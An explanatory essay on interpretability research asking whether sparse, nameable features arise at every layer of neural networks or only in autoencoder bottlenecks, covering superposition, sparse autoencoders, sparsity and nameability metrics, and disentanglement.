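# Do sparse, nameable features occur in every layer of a neural network, or only in autoencoder bottlenecks?

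## What the question asks: layers, bottlenecks and features

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs another list of numbers. Training sets the weights, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate numbers will represent. Interpretability researchers try to find out, largely by searching for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image or the presence of Korean in a document. A unit that tracks a feature is most useful when it is nameable, meaning that a short description predicts its activity on new inputs, and when it belongs to a sparse set, meaning that only a few members of the set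 are active at a time.

An obvious place to look for sparse, nameable features is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a restricted code and then reconstructs it. It is less clear whether they also occur in the ordinary layers of networks without such a code, and whether they occur there at every depth. The terms people use to ask this are ambiguous, since "layer" can mean several different vectors and "encoder-decoder" can mean three different kinds of network.

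### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one position in the input. In a language model, each position is a token, which is a word or a piece of one.

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and sends it through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions; the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it:

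h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, Anthropic, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every part of every block reads from the stream and adds its result back, but the stream itself does no processing.

The MLP first widens the vector, typically by a factor of four. It computes each number in this wide layer by comparing the incoming vector with a learned pattern and passing the result through a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for these values. Each neuron has its own output direction. The MLP weights these directions by how strongly the neurons fire, adds them up, and writes the sum back to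 the stream.

A single block therefore has several vectors to inspect. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied three of them at each chosen depth in Google's Gemma 2 9B: the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The MLP's neuron activations are a fourth. A finding about one may not hold for the others, even in the same block.

They differ mainly in whether their individual coordinates mean anything. Ferrando and colleagues argue this by considering two layers that only multiply, so that the output is xAB. Replacing A with AO, where O is a rotation, and B with O⁻¹B rotates the intermediate vector but leaves the output unchanged. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which has two nonzero numbers instead of one. With a ReLU between the layers, the second layer can no longer undo the rotation this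 way, because zeroing the negative numbers before a rotation gives a different result from zeroing them after it.

Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that transformer MLPs have a privileged basis and the residual stream doesn't. It adds that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Without one, the number of active coordinates depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, so *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) says there is no reason to expect sparsity among the coordinates of the residual stream. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that these coordinates do have some special status in trained transformers. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales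 its updates separately for each coordinate.

### Three things called "encoder-decoder"

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder maps the input x to a code z, a decoder maps z to a reconstruction x̂, and training reduces the difference between x and x̂. The network could do this by copying x, so designers restrict the code, either by giving it fewer numbers than the input or by giving it many numbers and letting only a few be nonzero at once. The restricted layer is called the bottleneck. After training an autoencoder on images, a researcher can examine what each code unit responds to. On one reading, the claim that nameable features occur only in bottlenecks means that the pressure to compress and reconstruct produces them, so a network trained without that pressure, to label photographs or predict the next word, won't have them. This assumes that bottlenecks do produce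 nameable features, which also needs testing.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has the same shape but is trained to reproduce the activations of another network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) started with a small transformer that had 512 MLP neurons and had already learned to predict text. They collected eight billion of its MLP activation vectors and trained separate autoencoders to reproduce them, with codes of between 512 and 131,072 units. The language model runs exactly the same without the autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) call the code a "sparse bottleneck layer", although the largest one they fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4 has 16 million units and is far wider than the vectors it reconstructs. The code is restricted only in how many of its units may be active at once.

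The claim that features occur "only in encoder-decoder networks" is worth arguing about if it means that the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the units of its code, correspond to nothing in the network whose activations it is trained on. That the latents themselves are in the SAE is trivially true. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They take no side, though they lean towards features having some existence beyond a single model.

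The phrase has a separate history in machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, describe earlier networks in which an encoder compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector and a decoder wrote the translation from it. They suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, particularly for long sentences. They instead kept a vector for every input word and let the decoder weight these vectors again for each word it wrote.

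Encoder-decoder transformers keep that remedy. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, a Google model. Its baseline version has two stacks of 12 blocks each, with a residual stream 768 numbers wide and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. The decoder attends to the encoder's output at every input position, so a longer text yields more vectors and there is no narrow code between the stacks. T5 is trained to predict the 15% of tokens removed from its input, not to copy the input. For example, if "for inviting" and "last" are removed from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the model has to supply those three words, with markers to show where they belong.

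Applied to T5, an encoder-decoder model, the "only" claim would mean that T5 has sparse, nameable features and GPT-style models lack them. GPT-style models are called "decoder-only" because they have no encoder stack, not because they are half of an autoencoder. There is little reason to expect such a difference, since the two kinds of model consist of nearly the same blocks. Ferrando and colleagues' primer focuses on decoder-only models, but they consider most of its insights relevant to encoder-decoder models too.

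"Bottleneck" also has more than one meaning. In the 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues use it for the residual stream of an ordinary transformer. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has to carry information from the 25 earlier MLPs to the 25 later ones. Each MLP has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so each group of 25 has about a hundred times as many. The model isn't trained to reconstruct anything from the stream, so the stream is not a bottleneck in the autoencoder's sense. Still, this shortage of dimensions is one reason to think that features might share them.

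### Features as directions

The usual account of how they share it starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In their 2022 paper Elhage and colleagues split it into two claims. Decomposability says that an activation vector consists of features that one can understand independently of each other. Linearity says that each feature has its own direction, and that the vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength:

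h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

The strengths x₁, x₂ and so on may depend on the input in complicated ways, since only the last step, from features to vector, has to be linear. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image network, where the vector for an elephant plus the vector for a pink ball comes close to the vector for a picture of both. A neuron that responds to only one feature is the special case in which that feature's direction runs along an axis. The hypothesis does not require features to have names. Elhage and colleagues allow for properties that people do not yet understand, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might learn to detect.

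It would be natural to suppose that a layer with two dimensions can hold two features at most. Superposition is the storing of more features than that, as overlapping directions, and three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Place three directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Elhage and colleagues note that this equilateral triangle is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

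If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). The three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first and second features are both active at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the right features but at half their true strength. If all three are fully active, the directions cancel and the vector is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. Partial cancellation causes the same problem. The first feature alone at strength 0.5 gives the same vector as the first at full strength with the other two at 0.5, so it is impossible to tell those inputs apart from the vector alone.

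The scheme works well when features are rarely active. If each of the three is independently active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs. That rises to 50% if each is active on half of inputs.

The first coordinate is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. A neuron that responds to unrelated features in this way is polysemantic. When only the second feature is active, both coordinates are nonzero, even though one direction accounts for the whole vector. "Sparse" can therefore mean that few neurons fire (sparse firing) or that few directions add up to the vector (sparse decomposition), and a layer can have the second property without the first. The word is also applied to causes, where a sparse circuit is a small set of units and connections that accounts for some behaviour.

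A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for far more features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still starts from the hypothesis that a residual stream encodes far more concepts than it has dimensions. This has not been established for large trained networks. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks on artificial data, and called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

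### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does store features this way, recovering them means finding unlabelled directions in vectors where they overlap. The SAE is the most common tool for the job. In the basic version, which Gao and colleagues take over from Bricken and colleagues as their baseline, it consists of an encoder and a decoder, and training minimises a loss with two terms:

Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

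Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Here x is an activation vector from the network under study, E and D are matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. Each entry of z is a latent with a matching column of D. These columns form the dictionary, the set of directions from which the SAE rebuilds x. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The analyst chooses the penalty's weight λ, and a higher λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. For the triangle above, an SAE with three latents could use w₁, w₂ and w₃ as the columns of D and the rows of E, set its offsets to zero, and rebuild every vector in which a single feature is active.

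Ideally, the penalty would depend only on the number of active latents, but a count gives training no gradient to follow. The basic SAE therefore uses a penalty that also depends on their size, which pushes every strength towards zero. Shrinking z while stretching the columns of D to compensate would lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so analysts usually fix the columns at length one.

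Two variants avoid penalizing the size of activations. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the k largest latents, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues sets each latent to zero when it falls below its own learned threshold. It penalizes the number of active latents, using an estimated gradient for training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses this design.

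### The rival answers

All these designs push the code towards sparsity, whatever vectors go in. That leaves four answers in play.

- Sparse, nameable features arise only where a training objective forces them, through a bottleneck or an explicit penalty. If so, ordinary classifiers and language models should lack them at all depths, and adding the pressure should bring them out.
- They arise at every depth of ordinary networks. The reasoning is that the world contains a great many properties of which any one input shows only a few, so a layer that represents those properties takes on their sparsity. The first and last layers should then pass the same tests as the middle ones.
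- They arise in some layers, or only in some senses of "sparse". Many neurons might fire in a layer whose activation vectors are nonetheless sums of a few directions, or a network might have clean features halfway up and a tangle near its output.
- The analyst's tool puts them there. An SAE should then deliver much the same latents from a network whose weights are random and which has learned nothing. Gao and colleagues point to the extreme case: an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could rebuild every vector perfectly, simply by having a latent for every spot in the space, and its dictionary would reveal no structure at all.

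## How sparsity and nameability are measured

Choosing between these answers requires measurements that are comparable across layers, and the obvious ones aren't. In most current language models, about 100% of neurons are nonzero at every layer. A description of a unit can score well on a standard test even if the unit doesn't activate on most of the tokens the description picks out.

### Three senses of "sparse"

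Take a layer with n neurons and write x for its activation vector on one input. The three senses of "sparse" then have these definitions:

- Sparse firing: on a typical input, only a small share of the n coordinates of x are larger in size than some threshold. If the threshold is zero, most coordinates are exactly zero.
- Sparse decomposition: a single dictionary, fixed for all inputs, contains K or fewer directions whose weighted sum comes close to x on a typical input, with K much smaller than n. Which directions those are may change from input to input.
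- Sparse circuit: a small set of units and connections accounts for a given behaviour, in that the behaviour survives when an experimenter switches off everything else or holds it at its average value.

A layer can have any of these without the others, with one partial exception. Rotating the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) takes it from one active coordinate to four, though it is still a single direction. That alone proves little, because every vector is a multiple of one direction, namely its own, which is why the definition asks for one dictionary that serves all inputs. So suppose the layer represents four features, one at a time, each on its own axis. A rotation can turn them into these four vectors:

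(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5)

Every neuron is now active on every input, yet a dictionary of four directions still rebuilds each vector with a single entry.

If all but a few neurons are exactly zero, the activation vector x is a weighted sum of a few neuron axes, so those axes already form a dictionary in which x is sparse. This no longer holds if the inactive neurons are small but not zero. For example, if 100 of 10,000 neurons have the value 1 and the other 9,900 are at 0.1 or −0.1 with random signs, only 1% of the neurons pass a threshold of 0.5. But the small values contribute 99 of the 199 units of squared length, and a few directions cannot reconstruct their random signs.

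Circuit sparsity is also separate from sparse firing and sparse decomposition, because it depends on which behaviour is being explained. If every neuron in a layer takes independent random values, firing is dense and no small dictionary fits, but the output may still depend on just one of those neurons. In a layer of a thousand neurons that each fire for a different word, each input activates one neuron, so firing and decomposition are as sparse as possible, but telling the thousand words apart requires almost the whole layer.

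### Counting active neurons

The simplest measure of sparse firing is the share of nonzero coordinates. Mathematicians call the number of nonzero coordinates the L0 "norm". The mathematical review *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) describes this count as the wrong notion for empirical work, because real data rarely contain exact zeros.

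Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with firing rates. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, used three measures on a simulated visual cortex. Activity sparseness is the share of units that are inactive on a given stimulus. Population sparseness is the degree to which the response to one stimulus is concentrated in a few units. Lifetime sparseness looks at one unit across many stimuli, and is high if the unit responds strongly to only a few of them. A single formula covers population and lifetime sparseness, as *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* sets out:

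S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/n)

Population sparseness uses the responses r of a layer's n units to one input, and lifetime sparseness uses one unit's responses to n inputs. S is 0 if all the responses are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 and its rotated version (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0, so a change of axes alone can change a layer's score from 1 to 0. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* applied this kind of measure to single units and whole layers of deep networks, using their responses to 2,000 photographs.

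Population sparseness measures whether a layer uses few neurons at a time, while lifetime sparseness measures whether a particular neuron is selective. The two can disagree completely. If one neuron fires equally on every input and the rest are silent, population sparseness is 1 on every input, but that neuron's lifetime sparseness is 0. If instead all the neurons fire together on one input in a hundred, each has a lifetime sparseness of 1, but population sparseness on that input is 0. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* reports that the two measures also correlate surprisingly poorly for some real coding schemes.

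Counting nonzeros worked tolerably for ReLU networks, since a ReLU outputs exact zeros. Most current language models use something smoother. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used MLP design of its kind is SwiGLU, found in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral:

MLP(x) = (xU ⊙ SiLU(xG)) W, with SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Here x is the MLP's input, U, G and W are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The neurons are the entries of the product in the outer brackets. For an input of −3, ReLU gives 0 and SiLU gives about −0.14. At −8, SiLU gives about −0.003, which is negligible but not zero. By a count of nonzero values, nearly every neuron is therefore active on every input, whether a few neurons dominate the layer or all contribute equally.

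Population sparseness (S) handles small nonzero activations better than a count of zeros does. With one neuron at 1 and 999 at 0.01, no neuron is at zero, but S is about 0.89. The alternative is to treat values below a threshold as zero, but the result then depends on the threshold. Zylberberg and DeWeese note that higher thresholds give higher activity sparseness. A threshold that suits one layer could also set every activation to zero in a layer with smaller activations.

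One way to make the choice of threshold less arbitrary is to base it on how well the model still performs. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) reports that separate thresholds for each weight matrix can zero 40–50% of the activations in SiLU models with little loss of accuracy. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, instead use a "top-p" rule, which keeps the largest entries by absolute value until their absolute values add up to a share p of the total, and zeroes the rest. With the values 4, −3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4 and p = 0.9, it keeps the first three, so the sparsity is 40%. They then lower p to find the model's "critical sparsity", the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its performance.

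This gives a usable number for any activation function, but the number depends on the model and the task. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by gradual denoising, the critical sparsity of the neuron activations was about 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 51% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Szatkowski and colleagues also apply the rule to all layers at once, so the performance loss they measure is for the whole network. Measuring how much sparsity one layer tolerates would require sparsifying only that layer.

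### Counting active directions

For sparse decomposition, the usual measure is the mean number of latents that an SAE activates per input. This is also called L0, and here counting makes sense because the SAE's code does contain exact zeros. On its own, however, it is easy to cheat. An SAE that never activates anything has an L0 of zero and reconstructs nothing. L0 therefore needs to come with the share of variance explained:

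R² = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The sums run over inputs, x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ is the layer's average activation vector. An R² of 0.9 means the SAE captures 90% of the variation around that average.

Raw reconstruction loss depends on the scale of the activations, so comparing it directly across layers can mislead. Suppose the vectors at layer 2 have a variance of 10 and the SAE's mean squared error is 1, while at layer 20 the variance is 1,000 and the error is 50. The SAE at layer 20 explains 95% of the variance, against 90% at layer 2, even though its raw loss is fifty times higher. Such differences in scale are expected in the residual stream, whose vectors typically grow longer with depth as each block adds to them.

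Activation scale also distorts L0 if the analyst uses the same penalty weight λ for every layer. If a later layer's activations are all ten times larger, the squared error grows a hundredfold, but the basic SAE's sparsity penalty grows only tenfold. The penalty then has a tenth of the weight relative to the error, so the later layer's SAE has more active latents even if the layer's features are equally sparse.

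A fairer method is to train several SAEs of the same width on each layer, at different levels of sparsity, and compare the L0 at which each layer reaches a fixed R², such as 0.9. The width has to match because a wider dictionary can reach the same R² with fewer active latents. This comparison still treats all variance as equally important. A few directions with very large variance may account for most of the 90%, while later layers may rely on information in the remaining 10%. Researchers therefore also replace the layer's activations with the reconstruction and measure how much the network's predictions get worse.

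### When a sparse decomposition is unique

A low L0 at a high R² shows that a sparse decomposition exists. But if another small set of directions from the same dictionary would reconstruct the vector equally well, we can't tell from the vector alone which set of features the network is representing.

Whether this can happen depends on how much the directions overlap. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary, meaning the absolute value of the dot product when both have length one. Bruckstein and colleagues give a condition under which a combination of K directions is certain to be the only one that sparse:

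μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

Suppose two different combinations of at most K directions produce the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most 2K directions whose weighted sum is zero. The direction with the largest weight must then be canceled by the others. There are at most 2K − 1 of them, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. This is impossible if (2K − 1)μ is less than 1, so in that case two different combinations can't produce the same vector.

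The three directions at 120 degrees have an overlap of 0.5, but the condition for K = 2 requires an overlap below 0.33. The decomposition is not unique, because the first two directions at strength 1 add up to (0.5, 0.87), which is also the third direction at strength −1. An SAE with a ReLU avoids this ambiguity because its latents can't be negative. But Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that such SAEs often learn a direction and its near-opposite as two separate latents. Those have an overlap close to 1, so the condition fails for any K above one.

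For K = 3 the largest overlap has to be below 1/5, or 0.2. For K = 50 it has to be below 1/99, or about 0.01. Large dictionaries can't meet the second requirement in the models that people usually study, because m directions in n dimensions have to overlap at least this much somewhere:

μ ≥ √[(m − n) / (n(m − 1))]

Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has vectors with 2,304 dimensions. With a dictionary of 16,000 directions, the largest overlap between two directions is at least 0.019 even if they are spread out perfectly, so the condition can hold for at most 26 active directions. Actual SAEs use more. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) used an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of about this size and 116 active latents per input, for which the condition would require the largest overlap to be below 0.0043. Valentin,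 Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, observe that the guaranteed number of active directions grows only with the square root of the dimension, and a guarantee for 50 active directions with a dictionary much larger than the layer takes roughly 9,800 dimensions.

SAE decompositions may still be unique, but this condition no longer guarantees it. The condition covers the worst case, so a single pair of near-duplicates breaks it for the entire dictionary. Valentin and colleagues call the largest overlap a "blunt instrument". Bruckstein and colleagues also give a much looser criterion, which requires K to be less than half the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. For randomly chosen directions in 2,304 dimensions, this allows K to be as high as 1,152. But checking the criterion for a given dictionary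 means searching through an enormous number of combinations, and it assumes perfect reconstruction, which SAEs don't achieve.

Nelson and colleagues propose an intermediate test, which checks whether the combinations of directions that occur in the data roughly preserve length, so that ‖Dz‖ stays close to ‖z‖. If they do, the code is close to unique for that data. They also prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough by itself, because for some dictionaries a second encoder can match the first one's accuracy while activating different latents on some of the same inputs.

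*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says high overlap is likely unavoidable in large language models. It describes recent work that retrains the model together with its SAE and forces the dictionary's directions apart, which makes the decomposition unique. This may be useful in practice, but it isn't evidence about ordinary layers, because the retraining imposes the sparsity.

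### Nameability as prediction

People used to judge whether a unit was interpretable by checking whether the inputs that activated it most had something in common. This test is too easy to pass, because people are good at finding patterns after the fact. A unit therefore counts as nameable only if its description predicts its activity on new inputs.

With millions of latents to test, researchers have handed both halves of the job to language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show an "explainer" model 40 short passages that activate a latent, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a description. A "scorer" model then gets the description and has to make predictions about other passages. They compare several ways of scoring it, including these:

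- Simulation, the older method, asks the scorer to predict how strongly the unit responds to each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- Detection asks only whether a passage as a whole activates the unit.
- Fuzzing presents passages with certain tokens marked, and asks whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the unit.

Detection and fuzzing take far less compute than simulation, and the two catch different mistakes. Suppose a unit responds to the word "bank" only in texts about rivers, but its description is just "the word bank". The scorer will spot the right token but wrongly expect the unit to respond to passages about money, so fuzzing can be high while detection is lower. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so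 all three are decent but imperfect substitutes for human judgement.

An explainer's description of a unit depends heavily on which passages the explainer sees. The strongest activations are a small and unusual part of what a unit does. A unit might respond most strongly to "Paris" in travel writing and more weakly to any European capital in any text, and someone who saw only the top examples would call it a Paris unit. Paulo and colleagues found that, in general, descriptions written from top examples are concise and specific but miss many of the weaker activations. A test that also uses only top examples won't reveal what they miss. Sampling from the whole range of activations can instead produce descriptions too broad to be informative.

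#### False alarms and rare properties

Even a test on the full range of activations can flatter a description, because most units are silent most of the time. Suppose a property is present in 1% of tokens and a unit is active on exactly those tokens. Its name catches 90% of them and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. For 10,000 tokens, that means:

| | Unit active | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
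| Name predicts "active" | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Name predicts "silent" | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Predictions of activity based on the name are correct in 90 of 585 cases, a precision of about 15%. Paulo and colleagues used a balanced mix of active and silent examples to compare methods. In a test with 100 of each, the same name gives 90 correct predictions of activity and 5 false alarms, for a precision of about 95% and an accuracy of 92.5%.

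Precision is even lower for rarer units. Paulo and colleagues report that a given latent activates in less than 0.01% of contexts. At 0.01%, the same name would be right about once in 560 predictions. A balanced score is fine for ranking descriptions against each other, but claiming that a name predicts when a unit fires requires weighting the result by how often the unit is active. In the 1% example, reaching 90% precision would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

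#### Missed cases

A unit can also fail to fire on text that fits its name. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They gave a language model the texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. On a very wide SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 latents had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People who compared the new texts that failed to activate a latent with the originals rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", close to the 83% for genuine activating texts, so the failures were mostly due to the latents rather than the new texts.

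That is only about 6% of the latents with good scores, but Tian and colleagues had already filtered out nearly four fifths of their sample, mostly latents that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the text was cut short. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. One known cause is that a general latent, such as one for mathematics, can fail to fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, fires instead.

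Detection and fuzzing also reduce a unit's activity to on or off. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that this loses information, since a unit may respond to several concepts at clearly different strengths. A unit with values near 1 for sports news and near 5 for business news is active for both, but the two topics can still be distinguished by its value.

### Hard cases for the definition

A unit that fires on one particular token, such as "the", passes every test, and a one-word description predicts its activity perfectly. The unit can fairly be called nameable, but it is almost no evidence of what the network has learned, since the token was already in the input. Even a network with random weights can have units like this. A high average score at an early layer may therefore mean only that the layer still contains the input in a recognisable form. It helps to report separately how many names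 refer to a single token and how many refer to something that takes several tokens to recognise.

The definition requires a short description because every unit would otherwise be nameable by listing the inputs that activate it. For example, if a unit responds to 400 unrelated words, a complete list of those words would predict it perfectly. Without a limit, a polysemantic neuron can also pass with "French text, or DNA sequences, or the end of a list". The limit needs to be a number, such as 20 words, chosen before the test and kept the same for all layers. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scores take no account of length.

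The hardest case is a unit that responds to something no human has a word for. The definition seems right to count it as not nameable, but it may still be a feature. We can check, without using words, whether the inputs that activate the unit resemble each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score for this, which averages the similarity between pairs of images and gives more weight to pairs that both activate the unit strongly. When people chose the more uniform of two sets of images, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 94% when the two sets' scores were far apart and 56%, close to chance, when they were nearly equal. The score relies on another neural network to measure similarity.

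A unit can also have an obvious name that input-based tests miss. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. They found no simple description of the inputs that activate it, and its detection score was 0.6, while guessing would score about 0.5. A low score can mean that the unit responds to unrelated things, that it represents something people have no word for, or that it is easier to name by its effect on the output than by its inputs. It can also mean that the explainer was too weak, since Paulo and colleagues got higher scores with larger explainer models. Scores from two layers are comparable only if both used the same explainer, scorer and method of sampling passages.

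## Whether a bottleneck produces nameable features

The usual argument that bottlenecks produce nameable features has three steps:

1. A restricted code forces the network to compress its input.
2. The most efficient compressed code gives each independent factor in the data its own unit.
3. Such factors have everyday names, like the size of an object or the direction a face is turned.

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) expect a network with limited code capacity to learn the most efficient representation it can. They hypothesise that this representation will be disentangled, with each unit responding to only one factor. Their method also pushes the units towards statistical independence, so it doesn't rely on compression alone.

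A narrow code has to compress, since ten numbers can't store 4,096 pixels exactly. Whether the factors have names depends on the data. In the standard tests they do, because experimenters generate the images from factors they have already named. Factors are less clear-cut in real photographs. In a collection of celebrity portraits, Higgins and colleagues found a unit that changed the picture from an elderly man to a younger woman, which most people would call two factors. But the weakest part of the argument is the claim that an efficient code gives each factor its own unit.

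### Rotating the code

Take images of faces that differ in only two ways, the angle of the head a and the brightness of the skin s. Suppose an autoencoder with a two-number code has learned to output exactly (a, s). A second autoencoder rotates this code by 45 degrees:

u = (a − s) / √2, v = (a + s) / √2

An image with the code (3, 1) now has the code (1.41, 2.83). The second decoder first reverses the rotation, using a = (u + v) / √2 and s = (v − u) / √2. This recovers (3, 1), and the decoder then continues as the first one did. Both autoencoders therefore reconstruct every image identically and have the same loss. They also compress equally, since both codes have two numbers. But u and v each change with both head angle and brightness, so neither has a natural name.

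The matrices on either side of the code can cancel the rotation and leave the reconstruction unchanged, as in any two linear layers, unless a nonlinearity such as ReLU comes between them. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees keep one factor per unit, so training for reconstruction doesn't favor nameable units. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) makes the same point with a three-number code for faces.

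Whether adding a penalty on the code helps depends on the penalty and the data. The sum of squares is 10 for both the original code, (3, 1), and the rotated code, (1.41, 2.83), so penalizing it doesn't break the tie. The sum of absolute values, which the basic SAE penalizes, is lower for the original code, at 4 compared with 4.24. But for an image whose original code is (1, 1), the sum is 2, and it falls to 1.41 for the rotated code, (0, 1.41). A sparsity penalty tends to be lower on the nameable axes when most inputs involve only a few of the factors. Every face has both an angle and a brightness, so here the penalty could easily be lower on the rotated axes.

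### Narrow codes and sparse codes

A code can be restricted by its width or by its number of active units, but tightening one limit makes it harder to tighten the other. Ten on-or-off units can distinguish 1,024 inputs if they can use every combination. If at most two can be on at once, ten units can distinguish only 56 inputs, and distinguishing 1,024 would take 45 units. A narrow code that has to reconstruct varied inputs therefore can't keep many units off. A sparse code needs extra units and a penalty or rule that keeps most of its units off.

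A code can also be too narrow to give every factor its own unit. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks, one of which had a bottleneck that passed five features through two units. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. An axis can be perpendicular to at most one of those five directions, so each unit responds to at least four features, however the pentagon is rotated. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) confirms some of these findings mathematically by deriving upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss.

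Higgins and colleagues agree that a code must mix the data's factors if it has less capacity than there are factors. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove something similar in *Complete or Sparse* for networks that classify rather than reconstruct. If a layer has fewer neurons than there are variables that matter for the labels, the best representation is generally not even a linear function of those variables. In their test with eight such variables, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at widths of two, four and six, and both were nearly perfect at eight and ten.

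*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that units can be polysemantic for two separate reasons: there are too many features for the available units, or the features are rotated relative to the units. Widening the code can fix the shortage of units but not the rotation.

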